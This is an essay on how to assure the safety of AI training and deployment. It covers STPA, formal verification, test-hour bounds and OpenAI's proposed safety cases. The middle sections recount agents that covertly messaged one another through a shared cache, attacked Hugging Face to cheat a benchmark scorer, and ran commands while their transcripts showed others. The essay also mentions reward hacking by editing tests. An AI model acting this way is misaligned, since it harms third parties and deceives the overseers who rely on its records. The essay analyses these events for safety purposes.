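Making the hardware ten times better adds 54 minutes to more than a year of operation. Running the model on two chips doesn't help much either, because healthy chips produce the same model mistakes, so the error rate stays at 10⁻⁴ per hour. A second, separately trained model would catch some of those mistakes. But if the two models share 10% of their errors, perhaps because they learned from the same data, the error rate is still at least 10⁻⁵ per hour.

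### When nothing is broken

Sometimes the specification leaves out a hazard. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus landed at Warsaw in a crosswind, on a very wet runway. Its software blocked some of the brakes until the sensors showed that the plane was on the ground, so that the pilots could not brake in the air by mistake. Because the plane was tilted and its wheels were sliding on water, the sensors took about nine seconds to show this. The plane ran off the end of the runway, and two people died. The software had done what its designers specified, and a more reliable computer would have blocked the brakes for just as long.

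Bensalem and colleagues point out that established standards such as ISO 26262 focus on hazards caused by malfunctions. A separate standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, because the system's performance is limited or its specification is incomplete.

With a learned model, the unwanted behaviour can come from training itself. The National Academies mention a system that was meant to tell bears from dogs but had learned to rely on snow in the background. Every weight in such a network can be exactly what training should have produced. For a system that learns by trial and error, developers must express what they want as a reward, which leaves more room for mistakes. If they reward a model for each program that passes a set of tests, the model may get the full reward by editing the tests, and training then makes it more likely to do so again.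 This is called reward hacking. Checking the GPUs for silent corruption would only confirm that they had computed the update correctly.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is a model that carries out a task by itself with software tools. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is an account of the break-in by two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, who spent six days at OpenAI.

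OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a target program through a particular weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Each agent had its own sandbox, which should have isolated it from the others, but the agents installed software from a shared repository called Artifactory. METR understands that Artifactory was not designed to prevent users from communicating. The agents left one another messages by creating folders in its cache, which required only permission to install software.

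About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files this way, and about 700 joined the attack. They were mostly trying to learn how ExploitGym's automatic scorer worked so they could cheat without being disqualified.

An isolation test could have found the message channel. A tester in one sandbox would write a marker through every service the sandboxes share, and a tester in another would look for it. Testing each sandbox alone could have missed the problem, because the agents were isolated only if the shared services also kept them apart, and Artifactory did not. Checking the tasks beforehand might also have removed some of the reason to cheat, although it is not always easy to tell whether a weakness can be exploited.

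No test of a chip, a link or a sandbox measures how a model acts when it has an opportunity to join an attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% took part, though they were copies of a few models, so these were not 533 independent decisions. Developers could look for this behaviour by giving whole agents similar opportunities in a simulation. METR's investigation did not cover how training had produced the agents' willingness to attack.

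The incident also made some of its own records unreliable. Agents found a way to run one command while their transcript showed another, and METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The cases METR saw were small tests, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. It had to use AI models to search the transcripts, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had run on ExploitGym. A model that checks transcripts from copies of itself may share their blind spots.

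### Starting from the whole system

Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that safety and reliability are different properties. A component is reliable if it does what its specification requires. Safety depends on how components, people and organisations work together, so Leveson considers it a property of the whole system. The Mars lander's software, for example, was reliable but unsafe. Something unreliable can also be safe, such as a parked car that won't start.

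In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), analysts therefore start by listing the losses that people want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands and receive feedback. For every command, they ask when it could be unsafe, then work out how each unsafe case could come about.

Applied to a training run with agents, the loss might be an attack on another company. One command is to pause the run, and it can go wrong in four ways:

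| Problem with the command | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it | Agents attack another company and the run continues |
| It causes a hazard itself | The pause also stops the monitor, while a program the agents started elsewhere keeps running |
| It comes at the wrong time | The pause comes hours after the first alert |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The run resumes before engineers have closed the way out |

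If nobody paused the run, the analysts then look for explanations. A defective GPU may have made the monitor miss the attack. The monitor may have worked correctly but read a transcript that the agents had altered. Or it may have raised an alert while the person on call was asleep. A component test would probably find only the defective GPU.

STPA can find such cases before anyone builds the system. Like a list of interactions, though, it depends on what the analysts think of, and it gives no failure rate. Leveson doubts that such rates mean much for software, but a company choosing between two designs may still want to know whether one is a hundred times more dangerous.

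There is also a good argument for testing parts, because unreliable ones undermine every test of the systems built from them. If engineers test a model on healthy servers and then deploy it on servers with a compiler bug like Anthropic's, the results describe a different system from the one people use. Hardware faults also make causes hard to identify, as in the training failure that occupied ByteDance's engineers for 14 days. Until engineers can rule out such faults, they don't know whether strange behaviour came from training.

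Leveson could accept all of this, since she claims that reliable parts are not enough. The practical disagreement is about where to direct limited effort. In the invented example, nearly all of it should go to the model, because it makes errors 10,000 times as often as the hardware. But this holds only if the 10⁻⁴ figure is right, and engineers can measure it only on machines that calculate correctly.

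### Proofs about the world

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) hope to replace much of this testing with proof. Their approach uses a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects. A verifier then produces a checkable proof that the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof can concern a probability, for example that the chance of harm is below one in a million.

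This is a contract for the whole system, based on the assumption that the world model is accurate. It wouldn't require a specification for every neuron, since the proof could concern only the system's actions. The researchers also suggest watching for signs that the world model is wrong and having a simpler, safe system take over if it is.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and can't give a strong guarantee about the physical world. He argues that the most worrying threats are too complex to model, and that nobody could measure the starting conditions precisely enough to make such a model useful. For example, proving that a chemical is harmless would require a detailed model of the human body and accurate data about particular people. AI might help build better models, but Dickson expects that to happen too late. Anthropic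 also thought in 2024 that a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety in the real world was probably infeasible. It suggested instead a clear argument that anyone can check, ideally with a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

The objection about symbols also applies to seL4, whose proof is about a mathematical model of a processor. That proof is still very useful, because engineers can state what they assume about the processor and test much of it, so the objection alone does not make such a proof useless. Complexity is a stronger objection. A world model for a heating controller needs some physics and a range of weather, but one for a chatbot would have to predict what millions of people do with its answers, and no test could show that it was accurate enough. Guarantees of this kind therefore seem most realistic for AI systems with a narrow job.

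### How long a test of the whole system would take

If the parts don't settle the matter and a proof is out of reach, engineers can test the finished system. This covers interactions and learned behaviour, as long as they occur during the test. The difficulty is time. At a constant rate λ of dangerous failures, the chance of a clean run of T hours is e^(−λT), as it was for chips, and it falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After such a run, a tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that

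λ < 3/T

| Rate to demonstrate | Hours without a failure | With 10,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ per hour | 30,000 | 3 hours |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour | 3 million | 12.5 days |
| 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion | 34 years |

The 10⁻⁹ in the last row is the limit for catastrophic failures in aircraft. A single failure during the test raises the bound from 3/T to about 4.7/T, so the test must run more than 50% longer to establish the same limit. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded that nobody can establish such low rates by testing. They also considered combining several less reliable programs, but the calculation would then depend on the programs failing independently, and testing for that independence would take just as long.

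The upper rows are more encouraging, because a developer can run many copies of a model and accumulate test hours quickly. But those hours count only if the tests resemble real use. Ten thousand copies working through the same tasks may provide little more evidence than one. Changing the weights creates a new system, so strictly speaking its T restarts at zero. A model may also behave better when it detects a test, in which case more testing would not show how it behaves the rest of the time.

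For ordinary software, confidence that a program has no dangerous faults can justify a lower expected failure rate. Suppose an assessor is 99% sure that a program has none, and estimates that if it does have one, it fails at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour. The expected rate is then 0.01 × 10⁻⁴, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. Proofs and careful reviews can justify this confidence in a short program. Bensalem and colleagues say this isn't possible for a learned model, because its failures are too easy to find and a perfect model probably doesn't exist. They recommend analysing both the model and the system around it, and carrying statistical guarantees from one level to the next. Methods for doing this are still largely a research goal.

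### The claims in OpenAI's proposal

On 28 September 2026, about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run (training by reward, for the most capable models). OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three technical parts, which amount to three claims:

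| Claim | Evidence or safeguards |
|---|---|
| Training does not encourage misbehaviour | Agents and people check the training data, graders penalise cheating, and developers track whether models recognise tests |
| Agents can't get out of their sandboxes | Models from the same training run try to break out, and testers attack every service that a model could reach |
| Monitors notice misbehaviour in time | A monitor watches the run live, and a priority alert goes to someone on call |

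Testing every service within reach would include one like Artifactory. The proposal also calls for transcripts that nobody can alter, which protects the stored record but doesn't help if an agent falsifies the output before the system records it.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the procedure in more detail. A colleague has to write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the training team has to answer it. Several senior leaders review the case, and each can veto the run. If nobody responds to a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically. A newly discovered weakness that could invalidate the argument also triggers a plan to pause every affected run. This last rule is valuable because a safety case can stop being true.

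All three claims depend on the chips calculating correctly, but none of them is about whether they do. The claims also do not cover a model in use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to the deployment of a system in a given context, while The Indian Express notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) also described safety reviews for later stages. It said that OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, and that the July incident had shown why developers should not rely on sandboxes alone.

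Using several safeguards is sensible, but their combined strength depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. If three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and fail independently, one attack in a thousand gets past them all. In July, agents broke out of their containers and used that access to falsify the transcripts that a monitor might read. One escape can therefore weaken both the container and the monitor, and multiplying their failure rates in a safety case would underestimate the risk.

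The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deception by AI models, will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company. Apollo will assess whether training rewarded such subversion, whether strong tests can provoke it, whether models have attempted it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo plans to publish two reports, and OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
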